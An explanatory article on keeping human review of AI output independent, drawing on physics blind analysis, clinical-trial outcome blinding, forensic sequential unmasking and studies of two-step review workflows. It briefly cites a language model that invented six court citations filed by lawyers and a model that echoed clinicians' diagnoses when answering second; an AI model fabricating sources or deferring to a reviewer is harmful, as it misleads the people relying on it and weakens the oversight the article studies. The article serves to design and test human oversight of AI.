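# Blinding, Independent First Judgments and Cognitive Forcing in Human Review of AI Output

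## What independent review means and how it is lost

In human review of AI output, a person (the reviewer) checks what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. Doctors check diagnoses from a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots), programmers read code that a model wrote, and paid raters judge whether an AI agent's plan is safe. Official guidance for clinical AI consistently calls for such oversight, but Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that the guidance rarely specifies where to place the check or how to tell whether it is working.

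Review is independent to the extent that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The best-known way to protect independence is blinding, which means withholding information from a judge until they have recorded a judgment. Physicists blind themselves by adding a hidden offset to their measurements, and AI review uses the same idea by hiding the AI's answer from the reviewer. Revealing the hidden information afterward is called unblinding.

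### Why the errors have to fall on different cases

Suppose an AI and a reviewer each judge the same 1,000 cases and get 900 right. If they are wrong on the same 100 cases, the reviewer catches none of the AI's errors. If their errors never overlap, the reviewer catches all 100. If their errors are unrelated, about 10 will overlap by chance, and the reviewer will catch the other 90 or so. The reviewer is 90% accurate in all three scenarios, so a manager cannot tell from accuracy alone how many of the AI's errors the reviewer will catch.

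The versions differ in joint error, the share of cases that the AI and the reviewer both get wrong. A related measure is the reviewer's accuracy on AI-wrong items, the share of the AI's mistakes on which the reviewer is right. The third measure, error correlation or phi, is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables, whether the AI erred on a case and whether the reviewer did. Phi is 0 when the errors have no association and 1 when they always occur together. It is negative when the two err on the same cases less often than chance would predict, which is the best result for a reviewer.

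How often the reviewer and the AI agree does not show whether the review is independent. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013), a philosophy paper, explains why with an example of two jurors. If both are competent, a "guilty" from one makes a "guilty" from the other more likely, because both are responding to the truth. A good reviewer and a good AI should therefore agree often, and their agreement can reflect shared successes or shared failures.

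### Influence and common cause

Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish opinions that causally affect each other from opinions that are merely correlated. Both occur in review, and both lead to overlapping errors.

Influence is the causal way to lose independence. The reviewer sees the AI's answer and moves towards it, much as a crowd that follows one opinion leader ends up no wiser than the leader. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI literacy. The clinician can also influence the model, which makes the model a poor check on the clinician's opinion. In a later analysis of 58 sampled cases from another trial that they cite, the model listed every one of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, against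 3% when it answered first.

Judgments can lose their independence through a common cause even when the judges have no contact. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who never speak to each other but all judge more leniently on sunny days, so the weather makes their verdicts go wrong together. In review, the common cause is usually a hard case or a bad input. A blurred scan or a patient record with the wrong medication list misleads both the model and the doctor.

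Knight and Leveson's classic *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested a widely accepted idea in safety engineering. The idea was that if several people write the same program separately, their mistakes will be unrelated, and a majority vote among the programs will hardly ever fail. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from one specification, under instructions not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random tests. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. However, more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed at the same individual rates but their failures had been unrelated.

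Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled one arrangement of the points and forgot the other. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

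A language model may also make the same mistakes as its human reviewer, because it learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up the shortcuts that mislead them. Amoei and colleagues raise this possibility for medicine and cite a study of screening mammograms in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI.

Blinding keeps the AI's answer from influencing the reviewer, but it doesn't prevent errors that both make because a scan is blurred, a case is ambiguous or they share a habit of mind. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a phi of 0.41 between human committees and AI models on safety-related questions, and the overlap was about as large for raters who worked without AI help. Hiding the AI's answer therefore doesn't justify assuming that the remaining errors are unrelated, an assumption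 that Knight and Leveson showed to be mistaken.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A blind reviewer, who answers without seeing the AI's answers, is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI was right. A second reviewer sees the AI's answer before giving their own, and is right on 40% of the questions the AI got wrong and 80% of those it got right. The last row of the table shows another blind reviewer, also 70% accurate overall, who has trouble with some of the same questions as the AI.

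| Reviewer | AI errors caught (of 100) | Objections to correct answers (of 900) | Reviewer's accuracy | Joint errors | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, unrelated errors | 70 | 270 | 70% | 30 | 0 |
| Sees the AI's answer | 40 | 180 | 76% | 60 | 0.28 |
| Blind, some shared hard cases | 50 | 250 | 70% | 50 | 0.15 |

The reviewer who sees the AI's answers has an accuracy of (40 + 720) / 1,000, or 76%, and the blind reviewer has an accuracy of (70 + 630) / 1,000, or 70%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would show everyone the AI's answers, even though the reviewer who sees them catches 40 errors and the blind reviewer catches 70.

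Phi comes from the four possible outcomes. For the reviewer who sees the answers, both parties are wrong on 60 cases and both are right on 720; the AI alone is wrong on 40 and the reviewer alone on 180. Phi multiplies the two matching outcomes, subtracts the product of the two mismatched ones, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals (AI wrong, AI right, reviewer wrong, reviewer right):

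(60 × 720 − 40 × 180) / √(100 × 900 × 240 × 760) = 36,000 / 128,125 ≈ 0.28

For the first blind reviewer the top line is 30 × 630 − 70 × 270, which is exactly 0.

The observed phi of 0.28 is nearly half the maximum possible here, which is about 0.59. Phi would reach that maximum if the reviewer missed all of the AI's mistakes. It could not reach 1 because the reviewer errs on 240 cases and the AI on only 100.

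Shi and colleagues use an easier measure to interpret, excess joint error, which is the joint error rate minus the rate expected if the human's and the AI's errors were unrelated. In the middle row it is 6.0% − (10% × 24%), or 3.6%. They show that the share of all cases in which the human is right and the AI wrong equals the human's accuracy times the AI's error rate, minus this excess. For the middle row that gives 76% × 10% − 3.6% = 4.0%, the 40 errors caught. At fixed accuracies, each percentage point of excess joint error therefore lowers this share by one point.

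Showing the reviewer the AI's answers lost 30 catches and avoided 90 needless objections, so on these numbers it is worthwhile only if a missed error is less than three times as bad as a needless objection. The AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer 70%, so the reviewer's answers should not simply replace the AI's. The reviewer is useful for the objections they raise. Suppose a second human, the tiebreaker, decides whenever the reviewer and the AI disagree. If the tiebreaker were always right, the only errors left would be the joint errors, 30 with the first blind reviewer and 60 with the reviewer who saw the answers. Blind review would give the tiebreaker more work, with 340 disagreements to settle instead of 220.

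Real data can show the same pattern. Shi and colleagues found that with one form of AI help, overall human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They did not establish that raters were randomly assigned to the conditions, so the help may not fully explain these changes.

Phi can also be misleading when errors are rare. In a hypothetical audit by Amoei and colleagues, a clinician errs on 9.5% of cases, a model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. Phi is only 0.10, but both err on 2.1 times as many cases as the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent.

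### Answers and artifacts

The example assumed that the reviewer could answer the question alone. A reviewer can do this when making a diagnosis, checking a factual claim, or deciding whether a court filing meets a legal requirement. In this kind of answer review, the designer can hide the AI's answer completely because the reviewer needs only the case.

In artifact review, the reviewer judges something the AI made, such as a program, a plan or a draft contract, and so has to see it. The designer of the review can still hide the AI's verdict, rationale and confidence. The verdict is the AI's answer to the question at hand, for instance "this code is safe to deploy"; the rationale is its reasons, and the confidence is its stated probability of being right. When one AI system writes a plan and another grades it, for example, the reviewer can read the plan without seeing the grade.

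The other option is for the reviewer to write down expectations before opening the artifact. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted code review, argues for this in the case of AI reviewers. An AI reviewer from a different company than the AI that wrote the code will share fewer of its errors. Without an outside specification, though, it can only check "code against code, not code against intent", and it cannot notice a requirement that nobody wrote down. Human reviewers seem to have the same problem, because a programmer who infers a function's purpose from its code will tend to conclude that the code fulfills that purpose.

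### Anchoring, over-reliance and under-reliance

Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift towards an answer they have already seen. Psychologists established it for numerical estimates, and *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it as one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions. An AI's diagnosis or yes-or-no verdict can influence a reviewer in a similar way. Some of this influence is sensible, since a reviewer who is right 70% of the time has good reason to lean towards a system that is right 90% of the time.

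Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that both terms refer to what people do, not how they feel about the system. It gives the example of lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. Fluent, confident prose makes such errors hard to notice. Under-reliance often comes from distrust after earlier errors, or from people overestimating their own ability.

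A wrong final answer does not show whether the AI influenced the reviewer. In the invented example, the reviewer who saw the answers accepted 60 wrong ones, but the first blind reviewer also missed 30. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, sorts cases by whether the first human judgment, the AI advice and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Someone who starts right and switches after seeing wrong advice has been misled, while someone who starts wrong and then receives the same wrong advice had already made the error. The older scoring method counts both as over-reliance.

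Telling them apart requires a recorded first judgment, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. Most of these measurements of over-reliance therefore come from people who had already committed to an answer. Since committing first is itself one of the proposed remedies, the measurements may understate over-reliance among people who see the AI's answer before giving their own.

Researchers can also measure AI influence with a comparison group. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies requests for court rulings against defendants who never responded. It defines over-reliance as following a wrong AI recommendation on a point that people without AI help got right. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the help also brought accuracy gains over unassisted reviewers. AI influence therefore varies in degree and can bring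 benefits as well as harm.

The word "over-reliance" can also mislead. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, a review of errors people make with computer aids, warns that the word suggests a single cause when there may be several, and that training or procedures aimed at the wrong cause will fail.

### The choices a designer faces

Someone setting up a review process makes these decisions in roughly this order. The early ones mostly reduce influence, and the choice of reviewers is the main way to address common cause.

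1. When the reviewer sees the AI's answer. An independent-first judgment is the reviewer's own answer, recorded before the AI's answer appears.
2. Which parts of the output to reveal at all. Besides the verdict, rationale and confidence there is the evidence, the source material that the AI found, which a designer can show without the rest.
3. Whether to add a cognitive forcing function, a step in the interface or procedure that makes a person reason before accepting a suggestion.
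4. For code and other artifacts, whether the reviewer writes a specification or tests before reading.
5. Who reviews. People with different expertise may stumble on different cases from the AI and from each other.
6. What happens on disagreement. A tiebreaker can decide, or a routing rule can settle case by case whether the human's or the AI's answer stands.
7. How much independence to keep when the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, since each blind judgment then costs time and brings more needless objections.
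8. How to stop first judgments from becoming a formality when the queue is long.
9. How to test the whole procedure on cases with known answers, including enough cases on which the AI is wrong.

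## How physicists and clinical trialists blind themselves

Physicists and medical researchers had to decide when to show people an answer long before AI systems produced any. Particle physicists often hide the result of an experiment from the team calculating it. In a clinical trial, the person who judges whether a patient has improved ideally doesn't know which treatment the patient received. Some forensic laboratories have examiners document a crime-scene fingerprint before they look at the suspect's. These fields have had to work out who holds the hidden information, when to reveal it, and what to do about mistakes found afterwards.

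### Why measured constants drifted towards published values

Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s came out about 17 km/s too low. A later study of those experiments, quoted in Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, suggested that an investigator looks for sources of error "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!"

This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose an experiment contains several undetected mistakes, some pushing the result up and others pushing it down. A physicist whose result looks too high will look for mistakes that push it up, correct them, and stop when the number agrees with the literature. Every correction is legitimate, but the mistakes that push the result down are still there.

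Albert Einstein may have made this mistake. *Blind Analyses* (Oser, 2010), a lecture to physicists, describes how Einstein and W. J. de Haas measured the twist of an iron cylinder in a magnetic field in 1915. They reported a ratio of 1.02 ± 0.10. The theory of the time predicted 1, but the correct value is 2. They knew that stray magnetic fields and poor alignment could distort the measurement, but thought they had dealt with those problems once their result matched the theory.

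Klein and Roodman looked for the same pattern in four quantities from particle physics, including the neutron's lifetime. They compared each measurement with the average published at the time and with the modern value. If measurements scatter around a value about as much as their stated errors imply, a statistic called chi-squared is close to the number of degrees of freedom, here about 83. It was 131 around the old averages and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements lay closer to the averages of their time than to the values physicists now accept.

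Klein and Roodman are cautious about what caused the clustering. They chose the four quantities themselves, and the clustering could come from influence or from an unnoticed flaw in a technique that the experiments share.

Bias can also enter through choices that look harmless. Physicists discard uninteresting events with selection rules called cuts, whose exact thresholds are often arbitrary. Oser imagines a student who applies ten cuts and sets each threshold between 0.88 and 0.92, always picking the value that makes the hoped-for signal largest. In 1,000 simulated datasets containing only background, this raised the chance of a "three sigma" result, which would ordinarily look like evidence of a real signal, from 0.2% to 4.5%.

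### Dunnington's hidden angle

Frank Dunnington worried about this kind of bias in 1932, when he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation needed the angle between the electron source and the detector, which had to be close to 340 degrees. He asked his machinist to build the apparatus near that angle but not exactly at it, and not to tell him the true angle. After he had completed the analysis and reached a provisional answer, he measured the true angle, put it into the formula and published the result.

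The trick worked because none of Dunnington's corrections depended on the exact angle. He could look at all his data and check every step, but he couldn't tell whether a correction had moved his result towards or away from a published value.

### Hiding an offset, a region or the true count

Most modern experiments are too complicated to blind by hiding one part of the apparatus, so physicists often add a secret number to the result in software. Klein and Roodman credit the first such hidden offset to KTeV, an experiment on the decay of particles called kaons. The program that fitted the data multiplied the true result by either 1 or −1 and added a constant. A random number generator chose the sign and the constant, and the analysts saw neither.

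The constant came from a distribution about 0.006 wide, and KTeV was aiming for a precision of 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the analysts couldn't usefully guess the real value from the displayed one. The hidden sign also kept them from knowing which way a correction moved the result. They had to reveal the sign early to fully evaluate their systematic errors. They removed the constant only a week before they made the result public.

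Oser recounts that in 1981 a group led by Fairbank reported electric charges of one third of the electron's charge on small levitated spheres. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that they repeat the experiment with unknown random offsets added to the charges. When the group subtracted the offsets at the end, the charges of one third no longer appeared. Because the repeat used new data, blinding may not explain the whole difference, but no one has since found credible evidence of free fractional charges.

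Blinding must also cover any graph that reveals the hidden number. BABAR, an experiment on differences between matter and antimatter, could hide its result by adding an offset, but anyone could have read the difference off a plot of decay times. The team scrambled the plots, and later replaced them with a single plot that combined both types of particle.

Physicists use another method, the hidden signal region, when they search for rare events. E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, looked for kaons that decay into a muon and an electron, which the accepted theory forbade. The physicists knew what mass and sideways momentum such a decay would show, so they hid that region of the data. They set all their selection criteria using events outside the region, then opened it and found no events. If they had seen the events first, they could have found something odd about each one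 and a reason to keep or discard it.

The method requires physicists to know where the signal will appear and to estimate the background there from events outside that region. Klein and Roodman also advise hiding a somewhat larger region than necessary, because the team can shrink it later but cannot enlarge it. One risk is that nobody checks for an obvious signal. The physicist Burt Richter told Klein and Roodman that his team, searching for a rare pion decay, had concentrated on reducing the background until they heard that another laboratory had found a signal about 100 times larger than an earlier limit allowed. He checked his own data and found that the signal had been visible from the first day.

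When the result is a count, physicists can blind themselves by letting an unknown number of false signals into the data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the sun knock loose in a tank of heavy water. Cosmic rays knock neutrons loose too, so the analysis normally discards everything in the 20 seconds after a cosmic-ray muon passes. For the observatory's second measurement, the experimenters kept the data from a small, secret part of those 20 seconds. The false signals this added were real neutrons, so they were almost impossible to tell from the true ones.

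The experiment also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%. If it had only added events, people would have known that the true count was no higher than the count on the screen, and a suspiciously low number might still have led them to look for errors in one direction. The final result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million in the first measurement.

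### The secret clock in the muon g-2 experiment

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, combines these pieces. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, circle in a magnetic ring while their spin direction slowly rotates relative to their path. Dividing the rotation rate by a measure of the magnetic field gives the muon's magnetic anomaly. An earlier experiment had found an anomaly that disagreed with the standard theory of particles, so everyone involved knew which values would be exciting.

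Detectors around the ring record the particles that decaying muons emit, and a clock with a nominal frequency of 40 MHz times the readings. Fermilab physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock to a secret frequency. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives its range as 39.997 to 39.999 MHz, or 25 to 75 parts per million below nominal. That range is about 400 times as wide as the experiment's final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million.

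Analysts could therefore inspect the data, fit curves to them and test whether different detectors agreed, but they could not work out the true frequency. *Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the true frequency. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that a cover and a lock kept the collaboration out of the crate that held the clock, and that independent Fermilab scientists checked it weekly. A second blinded clock let them confirm that the first was stable.

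The teams also had to stay blind to each other. Oser points out that a second analysis offers little protection if the analysts stop checking as soon as their answer matches the first. For the experiment's first dataset, each team typed in its own phrase, which a program turned into a random shift of up to about 24 parts per million. *Measurement of the anomalous precession frequency of the muon* (2021) explains that the same phrase always produced the same shift. A team could therefore see how its result changed between versions of its analysis without knowing how it compared with any other team's.

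Five teams analysed the final dataset, and the collaboration unblinded the results in two stages. Once every team had finished and independent reviewers had checked its methods and error estimates, all five switched to a common offset that was still unknown. They could then compare their results with each other but not with the theory. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that this comparison revealed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the final average. Fixing them changed the values by a few parts per billion. The collaboration removed the clock's offset only after it had completed and frozen every part of the calculation.

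### Who holds the key, and what happens to late errors

Anyone who knows how to unblind the data should take no part in analysing it. At J-PARC, a Japanese accelerator laboratory, neither the author of the blinding program nor the keeper of the password may analyse the data, according to *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025). The physicists also rehearsed the procedure on an earlier measurement, taking data in 2022 and revealing the hidden offset, −1,926 Hz, in May 2023.

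Klein and Roodman recommend that a wider group than the analysts alone approve unblinding. At Fermilab the collaboration had to agree unanimously that the analysis was ready. Blinding also delays some checks until after the reveal. *Muon g-2* (2024), which sets out a blinding scheme for part of the theoretical prediction, notes that the full effect of new data or a changed method would not become clear until then.

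Physicists who blind themselves don't have to publish a result they know is wrong. If the reveal exposes a mistake, Oser advises them to disclose the blind answer, explain why they think it is wrong, and report the corrected answer as no longer blind. He also recommends writing down beforehand which checks will follow the reveal and how the team might act on them. In the 1980s, one group testing Newton's law of gravity had an outsider keep the exact mass of a test weight secret from it. When the group later improved its analysis, it published both the improvements and the earlier measurement.

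Mistakes got past the blinding in the g-2 experiment too. While working on the final dataset, the collaboration found that its two published results needed three corrections: one for small drifts in the detectors' sensitivity, one for stray magnetic fields from the magnets that steer the muons, and one for a sign error in part of a formula. Together, the corrections moved those results by 50 and 98 parts per billion, well within the stated uncertainties. The collaboration settled the corrections before it unblinded the new data, so nobody could know whether they would bring the old results closer to the new one.

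### Blinded outcome assessment in clinical trials

Drug trials can often hide the treatment from patients and doctors by giving a placebo. Trials of surgery or psychotherapy usually can't, but researchers can still use blinded outcome assessment, in which someone who doesn't know which treatment the patient had examines the patient or reads the scan. *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors* explains that this matters most for subjective outcomes, such as how well a patient can walk, and should matter little for an objective one such as death.

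Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, compared how blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcomes within the same trials. The main analysis covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients, and most of the outcomes were subjective. For each trial, they calculated the treatment effect from each assessor's judgments as an odds ratio (the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it). They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. A result below 1 means that the unblinded assessor's judgments made the treatment look better.

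The average ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. Misclassifying a median of only 3% of patients per trial caused this bias, and the two assessors agreed on most patients.

Changing the assessments of a few patients can make an ineffective treatment look beneficial. Suppose 100 people receive a treatment and 100 do not, and a blinded assessor finds that 16 in each group do badly. The odds ratio is 1, so the treatment has no effect. An unblinded assessor agrees about 194 of the 200 patients (97%) but moves three treated patients from "badly" to "well" and three untreated patients from "well" to "badly". Now 13 treated and 19 untreated patients are counted as doing badly, and the odds ratio is (13/87) / (19/81), or 0.64, which indicates a benefit that doesn't exist.

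Reviews with the same design found similar bias for other types of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.73 for time-to-event outcomes, and on continuous scales unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by 0.23 of a standard deviation. A larger review by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, covering 66 trials with 9,451 patients, found a ratio of 0.71, an exaggeration of 29%.

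By contrast, the MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020), found no evidence of an average difference in estimated effects between blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments, whether the people blinded were patients, healthcare providers or outcome assessors. It covered 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. The ratio for trials that did not report being double blind was 1.02 (interval 0.90 to 1.13), where 1 means no difference. Some estimates were imprecise, however. When patients reported their own outcomes, the ratio for not blinding them was 0.91, and the interval of 0.61 to 1.34 is compatible with a large bias or none.

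Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgments of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared whole trials, which can differ in size, quality and much else. MetaBLIND adjusted for some of these differences, but its conclusion lists residual confounding as a possible explanation. A trial that isn't double-blind may still have a blinded outcome assessor, so comparing double-blind trials with other trials could hide the effect of blinding the assessor.

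The comparisons within trials have weaknesses too. Researchers who use two assessors may do so because they already expect bias, which would make their trials unrepresentative. Some of the gap between assessors may also reflect differences in their training or their relationship with the patient. Across the 21 trials the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so assessors who knew the treatment did not always favour it, and biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

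Comparisons within trials are better evidence of how knowledge affects a judgment, because they hold the patients constant. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review that covered both designs, similarly found that unblinded assessors probably inflate benefits, with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials and low certainty from those between trials. MetaBLIND recommends that trials keep blinding as a safeguard until someone replicates its findings.

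### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged or incomplete, so an examiner has to decide which marks are real features of the finger. If the suspect's clean print is beside it, the examiner can start to see an ambiguous mark as whatever the clean print has in that place. In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An official investigation later concluded that they had read some features of his prints back into the crime-scene print.

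Sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner first studies the trace alone, marks its features, and records whether it is good enough to compare, and only then sees the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the first reading but has to document the change, and the original stays on file. A DNA analyst can work the same way with a mixed or degraded sample, deciding which faint signals are real before seeing the suspect's profile. Information that the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession, can stay hidden throughout.

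### What carries over to AI review

Sequential unmasking is the closest of these models to AI review. A trial assessor never needs to learn which treatment a patient had, but a forensic examiner must eventually look at the suspect's print, and a reviewer must eventually deal with the AI's answer. The reviewer can follow the same order as the examiner, committing to an answer that the system logs and locks before showing the AI's. The log keeps both answers and the reason for any change.

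Some of the physicists' methods carry over to the review of AI output. A reviewer who can open the AI's answer in another window is not blind, just as the g-2 team would not have been blind if it had held a key to the clock's crate. Several reviewers can also unblind in two stages, comparing their answers with each other before any of them sees the AI's. A manager can slip test cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue, much as the Sudbury experiment included false neutrons in its data.

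The hidden offset mostly does not carry over to the review of AI output, because it needs a numerical result. A finding such as "this scan shows a tumour" has no number to offset, and flipping the AI's yes or no at random would only remove its information. An offset might still work when the AI's output is a figure such as a cost forecast, since reviewers could examine the assumptions and source data without seeing the real total.

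Klein and Roodman say that none of the techniques they describe, and perhaps no blind technique, can work when people pick out signals by inspecting events one at a time. Most AI review is done this way. A physicist can make thousands of small decisions carefully while the result they produce stays hidden, but a reviewer's decision on a case is itself the result.

An offset also protects against existing expectations. The g-2 analysts knew the published value of the anomaly to many decimal places and still could not steer towards it. Hiding the AI's answer gives a reviewer less protection. After seeing a few hundred answers revealed, the reviewer may have learned what the AI usually concludes about a certain kind of case, and can anchor on the answer they expect.

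## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

In a two-step workflow, the reviewer answers the question alone before seeing the AI's answer, which is the same order a forensic examiner follows. In a one-step workflow, the reviewer sees the case and the AI's answer together.

### The procedure

The system first shows the reviewer the case and hides all of the AI's output. The reviewer records an answer, the main reasons for it and a confidence level. The system locks this entry and then reveals the AI's answer. The reviewer can keep the first answer or log a replacement beside it, with a reason.

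Without the lock, a reviewer could type a placeholder, read the AI's answer and then change the entry. The recorded reasons help show whether a reviewer changed their mind because of a fact they had overlooked or only because the AI disagreed. The confidence rating also helps with this, because giving up an answer they were 55% sure of is less worrying than giving up one they were 95% sure of.

A log of the reviewer's first and final answers also lets a manager measure how the AI influences the reviewer. Suppose the AI makes 100 mistakes, and the reviewer's first answers are right on 70 of them but the final answers are right on only 50. Seeing the AI's answers then led the reviewer to miss 20 more mistakes. A one-step workflow would record only the final answers, so the manager couldn't measure this drop.

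### An accounting protocol that enforces the order

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, turn this procedure into a detailed specification for accountants who use a language model. One of their examples is an auditor who must decide whether there is substantial doubt that a client can stay in business. Their protocol has four stages:

- **Stage A:** The auditor records a conclusion, the key evidence behind it and a confidence level from 0 to 100%. The panel with the model's output stays hidden until then.
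- **Stage B:** The model's conclusion appears, with a reason for each claim, a link to the place in the files that should support it, and a list of missing information and unresolved assumptions.
- **Stage C:** The auditor rates their agreement with the model from 1 to 7. They also write down what evidence one of them used and the other did not, and where their reasoning differs from the model's.
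- **Stage D:** The auditor signs a final conclusion, which may differ from the model's. The record keeps the material from every earlier stage.

Huang and colleagues also wrote a program that checks the order of events in a log. It rejects a log if the model's answer appears before the first estimate, or if the auditor signs off while a challenge to the model is unanswered. It also checks that the answer the auditor saw matches the stored copy. The program correctly classified all 26 made-up logs they tested, 5 valid and 21 with deliberate faults. Software can therefore enforce the order, but the program cannot detect whether the auditor gave the first estimate any thought.

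Nobody has tested whether the protocol changes how accountants behave. Huang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether Stage A reduces harmful reliance on the model or makes accountants stick to their own wrong estimates. The experiment they outline could not settle this because every participant would record a first estimate. It would need a comparison group that skips Stage A.

### One-step and two-step workflows in veterinary radiology

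Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated 60% or higher. Eleven of the radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing it and could then revise their diagnosis.

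The correct answers came from 10 to 13 other radiologists who had independently labelled each image. A finding counted as present if at least half had reported it. Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which those radiologists had disagreed most, to make the task hard.

| Measure | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
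| Overall accuracy (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Sought a second opinion on a finding they reported but the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

The difference in agreement looks small because most findings were absent and both the AI and the radiologists usually marked them absent. The effect of the red triangles is clearer near the 60% threshold. A finding the AI rated at 59% hardly differs from one it rated at 60%, but only the second got a triangle. One-step radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for two-step radiologists. The triangle had more influence on radiologists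 who saw it before making up their minds.

The influence helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Suppose the accuracies in the table applied to 1,000 findings and the AI was right on 940 of them, as its overall accuracy implies. One-step radiologists would be right on about 19 more of those 940 findings than two-step radiologists, but would catch about 2 fewer of the AI's 60 mistakes. On these numbers, the two-step workflow is worthwhile only if missing one of the AI's mistakes is at least about eight times as bad as wrongly rejecting a correct answer. This estimate is rough because the standard errors for accuracy on the AI's mistakes were 2 and 4 percentage points.

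Answering first didn't take noticeably longer, though Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to. The median time per image was 139 seconds in the one-step group and 152 seconds in the two-step group, but the averages were 191 and 189 seconds. Times varied widely between radiologists, which could hide a real difference, and those in the two-step group often spent little time on the AI's output once they saw it.

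The researchers also asked whether the radiologists would consult a colleague before settling a diagnosis. One-step radiologists were more likely than two-step radiologists to say they would when they had reported something the AI hadn't flagged. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the rates were 22% for one-step radiologists and 9% for two-step radiologists. One-step radiologists seem to have been more inclined to treat the AI's disagreement as a reason for doubt. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so these rates are imprecise.

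Radiologists in the two-step group also liked the AI less. They gave it an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale for whether it made them faster, compared with 4.2 from the one-step group. They seemed less willing to use such a tool in their daily work (3.2 against 4.2), though that difference could be due to chance.

Most of these comparisons are uncertain because the study had only 19 participants. Fogliato and colleagues used a looser threshold for statistical significance than usual (p below 0.1), and estimated before the experiment that they had about a 60% chance of detecting the effect on agreement they expected. The radiologists saw one image per animal, without its medical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

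### Experiments on predicting risk

Earlier experiments used lay people recruited online, and the results differ. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, make predictions with the help of an algorithm's risk assessments. According to Fogliato and colleagues, requiring the workers to make their own prediction before seeing the assessments marginally improved overall performance.

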